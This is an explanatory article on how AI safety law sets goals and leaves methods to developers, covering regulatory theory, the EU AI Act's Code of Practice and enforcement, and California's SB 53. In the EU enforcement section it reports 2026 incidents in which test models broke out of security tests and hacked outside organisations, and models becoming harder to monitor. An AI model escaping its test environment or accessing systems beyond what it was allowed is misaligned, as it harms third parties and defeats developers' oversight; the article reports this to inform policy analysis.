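# How regulatory goals shape the way firms carry out AI safety obligations

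## How a law can set a safety goal and leave the means to the firm

In September 2025 the attorneys general of California and Delaware, Rob Bonta and Kathleen Jennings, sent OpenAI a letter about ChatGPT's safety. They had two recent cases in mind. The parents of a 16-year-old Californian had sued the company over their son's suicide, and a man in Connecticut had killed his mother and himself after the chatbot allegedly validated his delusions about her. Bonta left OpenAI to decide what to change. "We leave it to them for the how," he said in The San Francisco Standard's *California puts OpenAI on notice about 'serious concerns' with ChatGPT's safety*. "We're interested in the outcome." He wanted a response within weeks at most, and said the company could face fines and criminal prosecution if it kept putting children at risk.

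In much of the law on AI safety, a legislature names a harm to avoid, or orders companies to plan against it, and largely leaves the methods to them. Governments regulated food, chemicals, mines and railways in similar ways long before they applied the approach to AI. The usual reason is that the people who run a process know it better than the officials who police it, though a common worry is that they also have reasons to spend less on safety than the public would like. Both points apply with some force to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models.

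### Three types of rule

Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, sorted safety rules by whether they regulate a firm's planning, its actions or the results. A *prescriptive rule*, which they call technology-based regulation, requires a particular action or technology. A *performance standard* sets an outcome and leaves the means to the firm. *Management-based regulation* governs planning by requiring the firm to assess its own risks, write a plan to control them and, in most versions, follow the plan.

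The theft of a model's weights shows how the three differ in practice. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone who copies them has the model. A thief can then bypass the developer's protections and use the model for a fraction of what it cost to train.

A prescriptive rule might require every developer to encrypt its model weights and keep them on machines with no internet connection. An inspector could check this quickly. But a model that serves customers has to run on servers they can reach, so the rule would need exceptions from the start. It would also do little to stop an employee from stealing a copy.

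A performance standard might forbid any loss of the weights to outsiders. But a violation would become visible only after the weights were lost, and perhaps not even then, since a thief has no reason to announce the theft. A more workable standard would require the weights to withstand a test in which a team of expert attackers, with a fixed budget and a fixed number of weeks, tries to extract them. The value of this standard would depend on how skilled the attackers are.

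A management-based version already exists in California, where the *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53) requires large frontier developers to write, implement and publish a framework for managing the risks of their models. Such documents, generally called safety frameworks, set out how a developer will identify, measure and limit severe risks. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), the framework must describe the company's cybersecurity practices for protecting unreleased model weights against unauthorized modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders. The statute specifies these threats and lets each company choose how to protect against them.

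### When each type fits

Coglianese and Lazer point out that any of the three types of rule would work if rules cost nothing to write and enforce. Officials could keep an endlessly detailed list of required technologies and revise it whenever the technology changed. But regulators have limited money and knowledge, so the choice depends on what they can find out cheaply.

One condition is whether the regulator can measure the result, or something that closely tracks it, as the fuel a plant burns tracks the carbon dioxide it emits. The other is whether firms are alike enough for one method to fit them all. That means alike across the industry, and also alike from one year to the next, because a required technology ages badly where methods keep changing. Together the conditions give four cases:

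| | Firms are alike and methods are stable | Firms differ or methods keep changing |
|---|---|---|
| **The regulator can measure the result** | Performance standard or prescriptive rule | Performance standard |
| **The regulator cannot measure the result** | Prescriptive rule | Management-based regulation |

Coglianese and Lazer offer the table as a guide for cases that are otherwise equal, and do not claim that management-based regulation belongs only in its bottom right corner.

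Food safety is a clear example. American meat inspectors traditionally judged carcasses by sight and smell, which cannot detect bacteria. Laboratory tests can, but perishable meat sometimes has to leave the plant before the results come back. The plants also differ too much for one set of procedures to suit them all. In 1996 the US Department of Agriculture therefore ordered meat and poultry plants to write hazard plans. A plant lists what could go wrong at each step of production, finds the points where it can control each hazard, sets a limit for each point, monitors the limits, and records what it does when something exceeds them. The department also kept some performance standards, for levels of *Salmonella* and *E. coli*, because a regulator can use such standards alongside required plans.

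AI safety seems similarly hard to measure. The result that matters most is the absence of a catastrophe, and a year without one is weak evidence that a developer was careful. Officials could use a substitute, such as tests of a model's abilities, but Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, regarded such testing as closer to art than science. The results depend on how hard testers try to draw out a model's abilities with better prompts, added tools or further training. The best way to do this differs from model to model, and the developer's own staff usually know it best. The methods were still unsettled two years later, when *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) listed unsolved problems at every stage of the risk management process.

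Measurement is also a problem in deciding whom a law should cover. Legislators want to regulate the riskiest models, but they can observe risk only indirectly. Most AI laws and proposals up to early 2025 based coverage on the amount of computation a developer used in training, and one California bill, which the governor vetoed, also used a training cost of $100 million. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes useful thresholds as compromises between what deserves scrutiny and what officials can measure.

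In *Leashes, not guardrails* (2025), Coglianese and Crum argue that AI is too varied for uniform rules because it is a family of technologies with different designs, training data and uses. They cite a Massachusetts Institute of Technology catalogue of more than 1,000 associated risks. Although they allow that a uniform test can work for a narrow product, such as an AI-assisted car brake that can take the same test as any other brake, a general-purpose model has no single function to test.

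That argument covers AI as a whole, but Schuett and colleagues counted only a handful of frontier developers, and those companies build broadly similar products. For them, the argument against prescriptive rules rests mainly on the pace of change. For several years, developers trained models to refuse harmful requests by using human ratings of the models' answers. By 2024, as Schuett and colleagues note, new research suggested that intervening on a model's internal representations of harmful behaviour might work better. A 2022 law requiring the older technique would have obliged every developer to keep using it.

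A regulator can approve each plan before the firm acts on it, or look at plans only during later inspections. Food regulators often lacked the first option. Coglianese and Lazer found that Canada required advance approval for fish processors, while the US Food and Drug Administration, which had less money to spend per plant, did not. An AI regulator has only a handful of developers to oversee, so it can at least afford to read every plan in advance.

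### What the regulator gives up

Unlike a police officer enforcing a speed limit, an official who reads a safety plan has no number to check it against and must judge whether the plan is good. Coglianese and Lazer argue that when a regulator knows too little to write a prescriptive rule or measure the result, the same ignorance also makes it hard to recognise good management.

The firm has reasons to plan badly, which Coglianese and Lazer set out in a simple model. Let *C* be the cost of planning and *M* the firm's gain from carrying out the plan, which is negative if the plan costs the firm more than it brings in. The firm learns *M* only after planning, so it decides whether to plan based on the expected value, *E(M)*. If *E(M)* is greater than *C* and *M* turns out positive, the firm will plan and act without any law. If *E(M)* is less than *C* but *M* would turn out positive, a duty to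 plan is enough, because the firm will want to act on what it finds. If *M* turns out negative, the regulator also has to make the firm carry out the plan. Coglianese and Lazer think the most common case is the hardest one, where the firm doesn't have enough reason of its own to plan or to act.

Their numerical example shows how enforcement can backfire. Suppose a firm sees a 10% chance that studying its operations will reveal a change worth $1 million to it. The study's expected value is $100,000, so the firm will do it if it costs less than that. Now suppose the regulator makes firms act on whatever they find, and the study also has a 10% chance of revealing a hazard that costs $2 million to fix. The expected value becomes 0.1 × $1 million − 0.1 × $2 million, a loss of $100,000, so the firm does better not to look. A frontier developer deciding how hard to search its own model for dangerous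 abilities faces the same trade-off, since it may have to fix whatever it finds. The regulator can change this trade-off by penalizing firms that fail to plan, but only if it can tell a real search from a perfunctory one.

A Massachusetts law required firms to study and plan how to use less of certain toxic chemicals, but did not require them to carry out the plans. In one survey, about 80% of facilities said they had carried out at least some of the projects they identified, which suggests that many savings were available to firms that looked for them. The state reported that its firms' use of toxic chemicals fell by 41% between 1990 and 1999. It is unclear how much of that fall the law caused, because several New England states without a comparable law also saw larger-than-average falls in toxic emissions.

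In the early years of the food-safety plans, compliance was poor, but *Salmonella* contamination fell. The Food and Drug Administration visited fish processors once a year, and in about half of the visits the product line under inspection was not running, so inspectors could review only paperwork. Three years in, most processors' plans still broke the rules. The Department of Agriculture kept inspectors in every meat plant, but in-depth reviews of 47 plants in 2000 and 2001 found significant violations in 44, nearly all of which had an incomplete analysis of their hazards. These inspectors could check whether a plant followed its plan, but they lacked the training to judge whether the plan was any good. Even so, *Salmonella* in the products that the department sampled fell by roughly 10% to 60%, depending on the product. Coglianese and Lazer warn that these before-and-after figures do not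 rule out other causes, but the declines suggest that the plans did some good.

Scholars use the term *symbolic compliance* when a firm adopts the documents and procedures that a law expects without changing the risky practice. One example is a hazard plan that omits the worst hazard. The firm doesn't have to lie to do this. Coglianese and Lazer note that it may just leave out any hazard that would be expensive to fix and that inspectors are unlikely to spot. The regulator may well have needed the firm's knowledge most for those hazards. New York City's law on hiring algorithms offers evidence of symbolic compliance in AI.

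### Vague principles and specific rules

A second argument about AI law concerns how specific a duty should be, which people often confuse with the choice among types of rule. Schuett and colleagues, most of them at the Centre for the Governance of AI, contrast rules with principles. "Frontier AI systems should be safe and secure" is a principle, while a requirement to test models for dangerous abilities with a particular protocol is a rule. The researchers treat performance standards and management-based regulation as related to the principle-based approach, but note that scholars disagree about whether the labels mean the same thing.

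The two distinctions are separate, because a management-based duty can be vague or detailed. Massachusetts asked for "a good faith and reasonable effort" to find ways of using fewer toxic chemicals. The US Environmental Protection Agency's regulation on chemical accidents also requires a plan, but it lists eight subjects that the operating instructions must cover, from first startup to equipment inspections, and requires refresher training at least every three years.

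The 2024 GovAI proposal was to begin with principles and add rules later. Lawmakers would first require developers to keep risks at an acceptable level, and regulators would closely monitor how each company did this. Regulators might require a safety case before each release, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system is safe enough. Some officials might work permanently in the developers' offices, and outside bodies would test the models and check the companies' claims. The law would become more specific as good practice became clear and regulators gained expertise.

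The proposal varies the level of detail by duty. Schuett and colleagues reviewed nine safety practices from a British government paper and judged that fairly detailed rules could already work for some. Reporting information about models was one, because officials know roughly what to ask for and companies have commercial reasons to withhold it. They wanted duties on dangerous-capability testing to stay general. They placed security, including the protection of model weights, in the middle because much depends on the details of each company's systems, but national security experts know a great deal about stopping sophisticated thieves.

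American nuclear regulation went the other way, from detailed requirements towards principles. The shift began in the 1990s, after it became clear that the requirements were burdensome and had not prevented major accidents such as Three Mile Island. Schuett and colleagues do not think this counts against their sequence, because the US military developed nuclear technology first and early nuclear regulators therefore knew more than the industry, while AI regulators start out knowing less.

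Schuett and colleagues concede that regulating by principle has drawbacks. Officials have to apply a principle case by case, which takes more time and skill than checking compliance with a rule. Companies are less sure whether they comply, regulators have more room to be arbitrary, and more of the responsibility for the outcome shifts to companies. Part of their answer is that frontier developers are rich enough to live with uncertainty. This doesn't address the burden on the public, for which they recommend urgently building up the regulator's staff and expertise.

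The proposal therefore depends heavily on one of the seven assumptions that Schuett and colleagues list, that regulators are better at judging a company's safety practices than at writing detailed rules for them. This sounds plausible because criticising a plan is generally easier than drafting one, but the meat inspectors of 2002 could not judge safety practices even for hazards that microbiologists understood well. If AI regulators do no better, a vague duty leaves the developer to judge its own work. Schuett and colleagues accept that relying more on rules might be preferable if their assumptions fail. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a paper on British AI policy, cites the proposal in recommending principles that do not dictate methods and a regulator that can adapt those principles as the technology changes.

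Coglianese and Crum take a similar position. They argue that AI regulation should work like a leash rather than the "guardrails" politicians often call for. A guardrail is a fixed barrier along a known road and needs no attention once it is in place, but they argue that AI has too many roads, which change too often. A leash lets the dog explore but works only while somebody holds the other end. In law, the leash is a required plan. The company documents what its system is for and how it might fail, sets up procedures to find and reduce those risks, and keeps checking and revising them. Regulators or outside auditors can inspect the records. The requirements are stricter for systems that could do more harm or have caused problems before, for instance through more frequent monitoring or a duty to get the plan approved.

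Coglianese and Crum cite studies that link management-based regulation to lower toxic air pollution and less foodborne illness, but they add that good results are never guaranteed and that, without audits, firms tend to "go through the motions". They also allow for prescriptive rules where the problem is well understood. In their example, which is close to the one that brought Bonta to OpenAI, the law could require a chatbot to respond with details of a crisis hotline if a user asks for instructions for self-harm.

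Duties to plan can be too rigid as well as too loose. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) argues that the European Union's AI Act, which relies heavily on required processes, specifies them in too much detail. According to the paper, the Act locks in steps that may suit credit scoring at a bank but be wrong for content moderation on a platform, and it misses harms that arise from how a system works inside a particular service. Two decades earlier, Coglianese and Lazer had warned that inspectors want precise criteria, and that each criterion removes some of the flexibility that justified the approach. Regulators have tried to avoid this problem by keeping the binding text general and putting the detail into voluntary guidance, although firms may come to treat the guidance as binding too.

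### Rivals and a common goal

AI safety laws aim partly at a *collective end*, a result that depends on many firms together, such as an industry without a catastrophic accident. One careful developer cannot achieve this if its competitors are careless. Being careful can also put a developer at a disadvantage. Schuett and colleagues expect market pressure to push developers towards spending too little on safety, especially if they believe that the winner of the race will take everything.

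Some groups get their members to contribute to a common goal through a *shared identity*, the sense that they belong to one group and should act for its good. Soldiers in a unit may have it, but companies that compete for the same customers and researchers have much less reason to. A law can try to get companies to contribute without a shared identity by binding all of them at once. This was part of the case for SB 53. A 2025 California State Senate press release said the bill would turn promises that several developers had already made voluntarily into law, and so "establish a level playing field".

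Evidence can partly settle whether it works to set a safety goal in law and leave the means to the firm. There is now a fair amount of it, from AI laws in Europe, the United States and China and from older industries with longer records. In each case it matters how precisely lawmakers wrote the goal, how firms used the freedom it left them, and what happened to those that fell short. Two larger questions depend on the answers: whether rivals with no shared identity can be held to a collective goal at all, and which penalties, checks and rewards make a firm do more than write a plan.

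## The EU AI Act: a legal duty, a negotiated code and an inspecting regulator

The European Union's AI Act regulates the most capable AI models mainly by requiring their developers to assess and manage risks. The law states this duty in a few lines, and a voluntary *code of practice* details one accepted way to meet it. Each developer that signs the code writes its own safety framework. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive body, has had the power to demand documents from developers, test their models and fine them.

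These rules concern general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Separate rules cover "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The EU had planned to start applying the high-risk rules in August 2026 as well. The date for the general-purpose rules did not change, but according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, an amending law postponed the high-risk rules until 2 December 2027, and until 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products.

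### A duty without a threshold

Article 53 of the Act applies to every company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market. The company must keep technical documentation, give information about the model to businesses that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. An official can check most of this by asking for the documents.

Article 55 adds duties for models with *systemic risk*, the Act's term for large-scale harm that the most capable general-purpose models could cause. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. As INNOQ's *Article 55* paraphrases the duties, the developer must evaluate the model, partly by having testers attack it, and must assess and mitigate systemic risks that may come from developing, releasing or using it. The developer must also report serious incidents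 to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, and protect the model and its hardware against cyberattack.

The most important duty in Article 55 is to assess and mitigate risk, but the article does not state how much risk may remain. Suppose a developer finds that its model could help criminals shut down hospital computers, and it adds safeguards that stop nine attempts in ten. The developer has mitigated the risk, but Article 55 provides no standard for judging whether one success in ten is acceptable. If the Commission brought a case, it would decide that question first, and the Court of Justice of the European Union could overrule it. No case had reached that stage by early December 2026.

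Article 55, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, gives developers three ways to show compliance. A developer that follows a European harmonised standard, a technical standard written at the Commission's request, gets a "presumption of conformity" on the points the standard covers. Until such a standard exists, a developer "may rely on" a code of practice to demonstrate compliance, which is weaker than a presumption. A developer that uses neither has to show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance".

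Under *Article 56*, the AI Office and a board of member-state representatives judge whether a code covers the duties in Articles 53 and 55, according to the text published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk. The Commission can also give a code general validity throughout the EU. The Commission could have set common rules itself if there had been no adequate code by 2 August 2025. Companies therefore took part in the drafting knowing that the Commission might otherwise impose binding rules.

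### What the Code fixes and what it leaves open

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice came out in July 2025, a few weeks before that deadline. The law firm Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act* lists its three chapters as transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The first two relate to Article 53 and the third to Article 55. The first commitment in the Safety and Security chapter is to write, follow and update a safety framework.

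The framework must contain *risk tiers*, which are levels of increasing danger. The developer defines the tiers, but they must be measurable and refer to what the model can do. The developer may add other measures, such as the model's tendency to misbehave. At least one tier must be above any the model has reached, so that the developer considers the next tier before the model reaches it. The framework also describes the safeguards each tier would require and estimates when the developer's models will reach a higher tier.

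The developer then writes *acceptance criteria*, the tests it will use to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. These must include a safety margin, because evaluations may understate a model's abilities and safeguards may work less well than expected. If a model fails the criteria, the developer must either withhold, restrict or withdraw it, or add safeguards and assess it again.

So the Code sets the form of the decision, but the developer chooses the level. One developer might require its strongest safeguards once a model can help a novice break into a badly defended small business. Another might wait until a model can attack a well-defended bank on its own. Both tiers are measurable and refer to capabilities. The Code limits the choice mainly by making the developer justify it to the AI Office. The AI Office then has the same problem as the food inspectors, who have to judge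 whether a plan is good.

Developers also have some say over which risks count as systemic. The Code names four that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For other risks, such as threats to fundamental rights, developers follow a set process but decide for themselves which are systemic. Lawmakers who had negotiated the Act criticised a similar division in an earlier draft. Their *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025), addressed to the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, objected to using a code to "reinterpret and narrow down" a text that legislators had agreed. They were concerned about models that discriminate or make it easier to manipulate elections. The final version still gives developers more discretion over such harms than over the four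 named risks.

### What the AI Office receives

A signatory sends the AI Office its full framework within five business days of adopting it. It also sends a *model report* for each covered model, normally by the day of release. The report describes the model, the evaluations and the safeguards. It also explains why the developer considers the risk acceptable and what could make that judgement out of date. A developer acting in good faith can send an interim report and deliver the full one up to 15 business days later. The AI Office generally does not have to approve these reports, so a developer can release the model before any official has read them.

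The Code sets deadlines for a first report on a serious incident, counted from when the developer learns that its model was involved. The deadline is two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. According to Latham & Watkins, the Code leaves the criteria for reporting such incidents unclear. The public receives less information than the AI Office, because signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

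The Code expects independent outside evaluators to test the model for each systemic risk, in addition to the developer's own tests. A developer may skip the outside tests if it searched early for qualified evaluators, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and found none. It may also skip them if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model.

A reference model has usually gone through the Code's whole process and been found by its developer to pose acceptable risk, although a model released before the Code's publication can also serve. The developer must know the reference model well and have no other reason to think its risk unacceptable. The new model qualifies if the developer foresees no materially different way for it to cause harm, it scores no higher on quick tests of the relevant abilities, and no known difference in its design or safeguards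 is likely to raise the risk. A smaller, cheaper version of an existing model might qualify easily.

This saves scarce evaluators from testing near-copies. But the developer makes the comparison, using quick tests that can detect only the dangers they were designed to detect, and a developer that wants to avoid an outside evaluation has a reason to judge the new model similar. The AI Office can dispute the claim, but only if it reads the report closely.

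### A developer's own framework

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025 version), one example of what developers write, tracks a few types of danger, including cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High for cybersecurity if, for example, it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. Before deploying such a model, OpenAI has to put in place safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Critical models need safeguards during development too. An internal group of staff advises on whether the safeguards are good enough, and the company's leadership decides.

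Article 55 requires mitigation without setting a threshold, and the Code requires the developer to set one. The developer's threshold for safeguards depends on the word "sufficiently", which its own executives interpret, so the question of how much mitigation is enough remains open. The framework is far more specific about abilities, naming the kind of attack that triggers a decision, than about how safe the result has to be.

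The same document allows OpenAI to relax its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI announces the change, judges that it does not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and stays more protective than the rival. This is a sensible precaution for a company acting alone, but if every developer had such a clause, one careless release could lower the standard across the industry. A legal duty that binds all developers is one way to prevent this.

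### What signing changes

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the Code, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta did not sign it, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act.

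Meta must still comply with Article 55, like every developer of a model with systemic risk. Signing the Code changes how a company shows that it complies. A signatory can point to the Code, while Meta, which refused to sign, has to persuade the Commission that its own methods are adequate. In its guidelines, the Commission suggests that non-signatories compare their measures with the Code's and explain the gaps, so the voluntary Code becomes a benchmark even for companies that refused it. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) adds that, in the same guidelines, the Commission promises signatories more trust and tells non-signatories to expect more requests for information, in more detail.

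Signing can also affect the size of a fine. Under the European Commission's online text of *Article 101*, the Commission must take commitments made in a code into account when it sets the amount. The article does not specify whether they raise or lower the fine. A company that kept its commitments could presumably ask for a lower fine, but signing gives no immunity.

### Did industry write its own duties?

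Critics argued during the drafting that the companies had too much influence over rules meant to bind them. The Commission invited model developers, but not the hundreds of other participants, to separate workshops with the experts who chaired the work. In the title of an April 2025 report on the Code, Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying, accused large technology companies of using "privileged access" to weaken the rules. The 5Rights Foundation's *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act* (2025) cited that report among its complaints.

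Defenders of the process have two replies. The first is that experts appointed by the Commission wrote the text and companies only commented on it (Euronews, 2025). The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI, chaired one of the groups responsible for the safety chapter. The second reply is that no regulator knew enough to write the rules alone. Virkkunen made a related point in October 2026, when she said that models had become so advanced that evaluating them was increasingly difficult and took talent, expertise and time (TVN24, *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*).

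The argument from knowledge is convincing for testing methods, which developers know best and which soon go out of date, but much less convincing for deciding which harms count and how much risk society should accept. Engineers have no special authority on whether election manipulation belongs on the mandatory list. A regulator with little technical knowledge could have set the list and a rough level of acceptable risk, and asked the developers how to measure the risk. The Code did part of this by naming four risks, but it left the acceptable level to the companies.

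The high-risk rules are a clearer example of the harm industry influence can do. Companies were heavily involved in writing the technical standards, which ran late, and some companies then cited the missing standards as a reason to delay the law. The 5Rights letter, from campaigners who opposed any delay, called this "especially regrettable" because, by its account, industry was mainly responsible for the lateness. Writing standards is slow in any case, but the law was delayed, and companies that helped write the standards benefited from their lateness.

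The AI Office may also be narrowing the gap between its knowledge and the developers'. In the same remarks, Virkkunen said that the office had sent companies guidance on carrying out outside evaluations along with its first requests for information. The office must also review the Code at least every two years, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. If officials learn enough from the developers' reports to tighten the Code's vague parts, industry's influence on the first version will matter less.

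### From a request to a fine

Christoph describes how the Commission's powers become more intrusive in steps. It begins by requesting documents and information under Article 91. If the answers are not enough, or if its independent scientific advisers raise an alert about a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model under Article 92, either itself or through outside experts. Under Article 93, it can order a developer to comply with its duties or reduce a risk, and in the most serious cases to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It may hold talks first, and if the developer offers commitments that deal with the risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.

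The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out what an evaluation can involve. Officials can ask for the model's weights, its source code and access to the machines that host it, at any level of access the developer's own employees have. They can make the developer switch off logs that would record the inspectors' activity. When the Commission chooses outside experts, it has to consider any contracts they had with developers over at least the previous 12 months. The AI Office can run the model itself, whereas American fish inspectors often had only paperwork to review.

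Article 101 lets the Commission fine a developer that intentionally or negligently breaks the Act's rules, fails to answer a request properly, disobeys an order under Article 93 or refuses access for an evaluation. The maximum fine for any of these is 3% of the developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph gives a lower ceiling of 1% or €7.5 million for ignoring a request or refusing access, but this does not appear in Article 101. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, Christoph puts 3% at more than €9 billion. How far such a fine deters a company also depends on how likely the Commission is to catch a violation.

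Before fining a developer, the Commission must send it preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written answer. The Commission generally has five years from the violation to act, and this period restarts whenever it takes a step such as requesting information. In an emergency, where there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests, it can keep a model off the market before opening proceedings, based on an initial finding that the developer broke the law.

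### Dialogue or early use of the powers

The AI Office regards technical compliance dialogues with developers as "a first tool of choice", according to the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. It held these dialogues in the year before August 2026 and planned to intensify them afterwards. It would use its formal powers where dialogue was not sufficient.

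Before the Commission's enforcement powers began, researchers and civil-society groups sent a letter urging it to use them "with confidence and resolve". Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations behind the letter, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably "set the tone for years". She wanted officials to concentrate on the few developers with the most capable models rather than wait for a major incident. Bengio, a chair of the Code's drafting, signed an open letter urging the Commission to make full use of these powers, according to CERNAI, a research centre at the University of Pavia.

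The case for dialogue is strongest when both sides are still learning what good practice looks like. Dialogue also suits a small office. In July 2026 the AI Office had 145 staff, including 34 working on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety, according to a Commission official quoted by Soares. The Commission had proposed adding 38 posts, subject to the 2027 budget. Christoph cites a recommendation by the think tank Pour Demain that at least 160 people should work on supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

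Dialogue with no visible threat behind it could teach developers that vague assurances are enough. Christoph looks to the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, for a middle course. Within months of that law's main duties taking effect for the largest platforms, the Commission opened formal proceedings against X, and later against TikTok, Meta and others. None of these early cases led to a fine in the first year, but Christoph argues that platforms took the law more seriously once they saw the Commission asking questions and publishing findings. Christoph does not measure this effect, but the example suggests that a regulator can use its powers early without imposing fines early, which removes much of the conflict between the two positions.

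American political pressure works in the opposite direction. Soares reports that President Donald Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened consequences after the Commission announced a fine of €890 million against Google under a different digital law. The developers that the AI Office supervises most closely are mostly American.

### The first requests

Incidents that could call for enforcement by the AI Office came to light in the summer of 2026, before its powers had begun. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a security test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then reported that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during tests. Both companies briefed the Commission before going public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue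 AI agent hacks*.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers before the office. An account on Mondaq, which publishes articles by law firms, gives 29 August, but that is too late, because Borak (2026) reported on 26 August that the requests were out, in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. The later date may come from a LinkedIn post that Virkkunen wrote on the weekend of 29 August, which AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) quotes.

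More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received requests. Virkkunen later said that about ten, those with the most advanced models, got questions on safety, and about 20 got questions on copyright and training data. She said the recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and Chinese companies. The safety questions covered how companies secure their models, use outside evaluators and monitor models after release. According to the Mondaq account, the companies asked about copyright had not published detailed summaries of their training data or joined the informal dialogues.

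The incidents soon became the main subject. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), summarising a Euronews report, states that the AI Office found the documents volunteered by OpenAI and Anthropic insufficient and then turned to formal requests. In September a Commission spokesman said it was high time for developers to get their most advanced models under control, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). The Commission was also building its own secure test environments so that it could examine models without relying on what developers told it.

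On 6 November the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions. It asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessments and security (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor.

Virkkunen told reporters in Lisbon that the Commission asked these questions because it lacked an overall picture, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). The companies had reported incidents, as the Act requires, but the Commission had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies were sometimes unaware of what their own agents were doing. This is a problem for any law that relies on firms to find and report their own risks, because even an honest developer cannot report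 an incident it does not know about.

The AI Office has also opened an anonymous reporting channel for people who work with developers, and businesses that build on a model can file complaints against its provider, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU*. Uuk summarises a November open letter to EU leaders, whose organisers included the think tanks Pour Demain and The Future Society. The organisers noted that the most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations. They wanted the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results, and to follow up its requests with evaluations, fines and removal from the market where necessary.

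The two companies' replies arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*. In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited people familiar with the matter who said the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month, or in January at the latest.

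Any such case may depend on whether the Act applies to a model that causes harm during testing, a question that Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised in October. Article 2 exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and OpenAI and Anthropic could argue that this covers their tests. But Article 55 requires developers to assess risks from a model's development as well as from its release and use, and that requirement would mean little if it began only on the day of release. Bloomberg's sources similarly suggested that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

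If the exemption prevails, developers could run their most dangerous experiments without being subject to the Act, as long as they had not yet released the model. The Commission had not taken a public position by early December. Its spokesperson told Bloomberg only that officials had sent requests for information and were assessing the replies.

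## California: holding developers to safety plans they write themselves

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, but lets them decide what to promise. Like Article 55 of the EU's AI Act, it covers some risks from unreleased models. Yet it apparently did not require OpenAI to tell the state when models under test hacked another company in July 2026. A watchdog group had already accused OpenAI of breaking one of its written promises, and OpenAI had replied that the group misread it.

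### Who is covered and what they must do

The statute, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53*, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model whose training used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including any later fine-tuning. That is ten times the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk. A company that has trained or started to train such a model is a frontier developer. If it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, it is a "large" frontier developer and has most of the law's duties. Smaller frontier developers are not subject to the law's fines, but they must still publish basic facts about each new model and report serious incidents, and they may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

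The statute defines *catastrophic risk* narrowly, as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; evade the control of its developer or user; or, without meaningful human oversight, carry out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. A chatbot whose bad advice gradually cost thousands of people their savings would fall outside the definition, however large the total loss.

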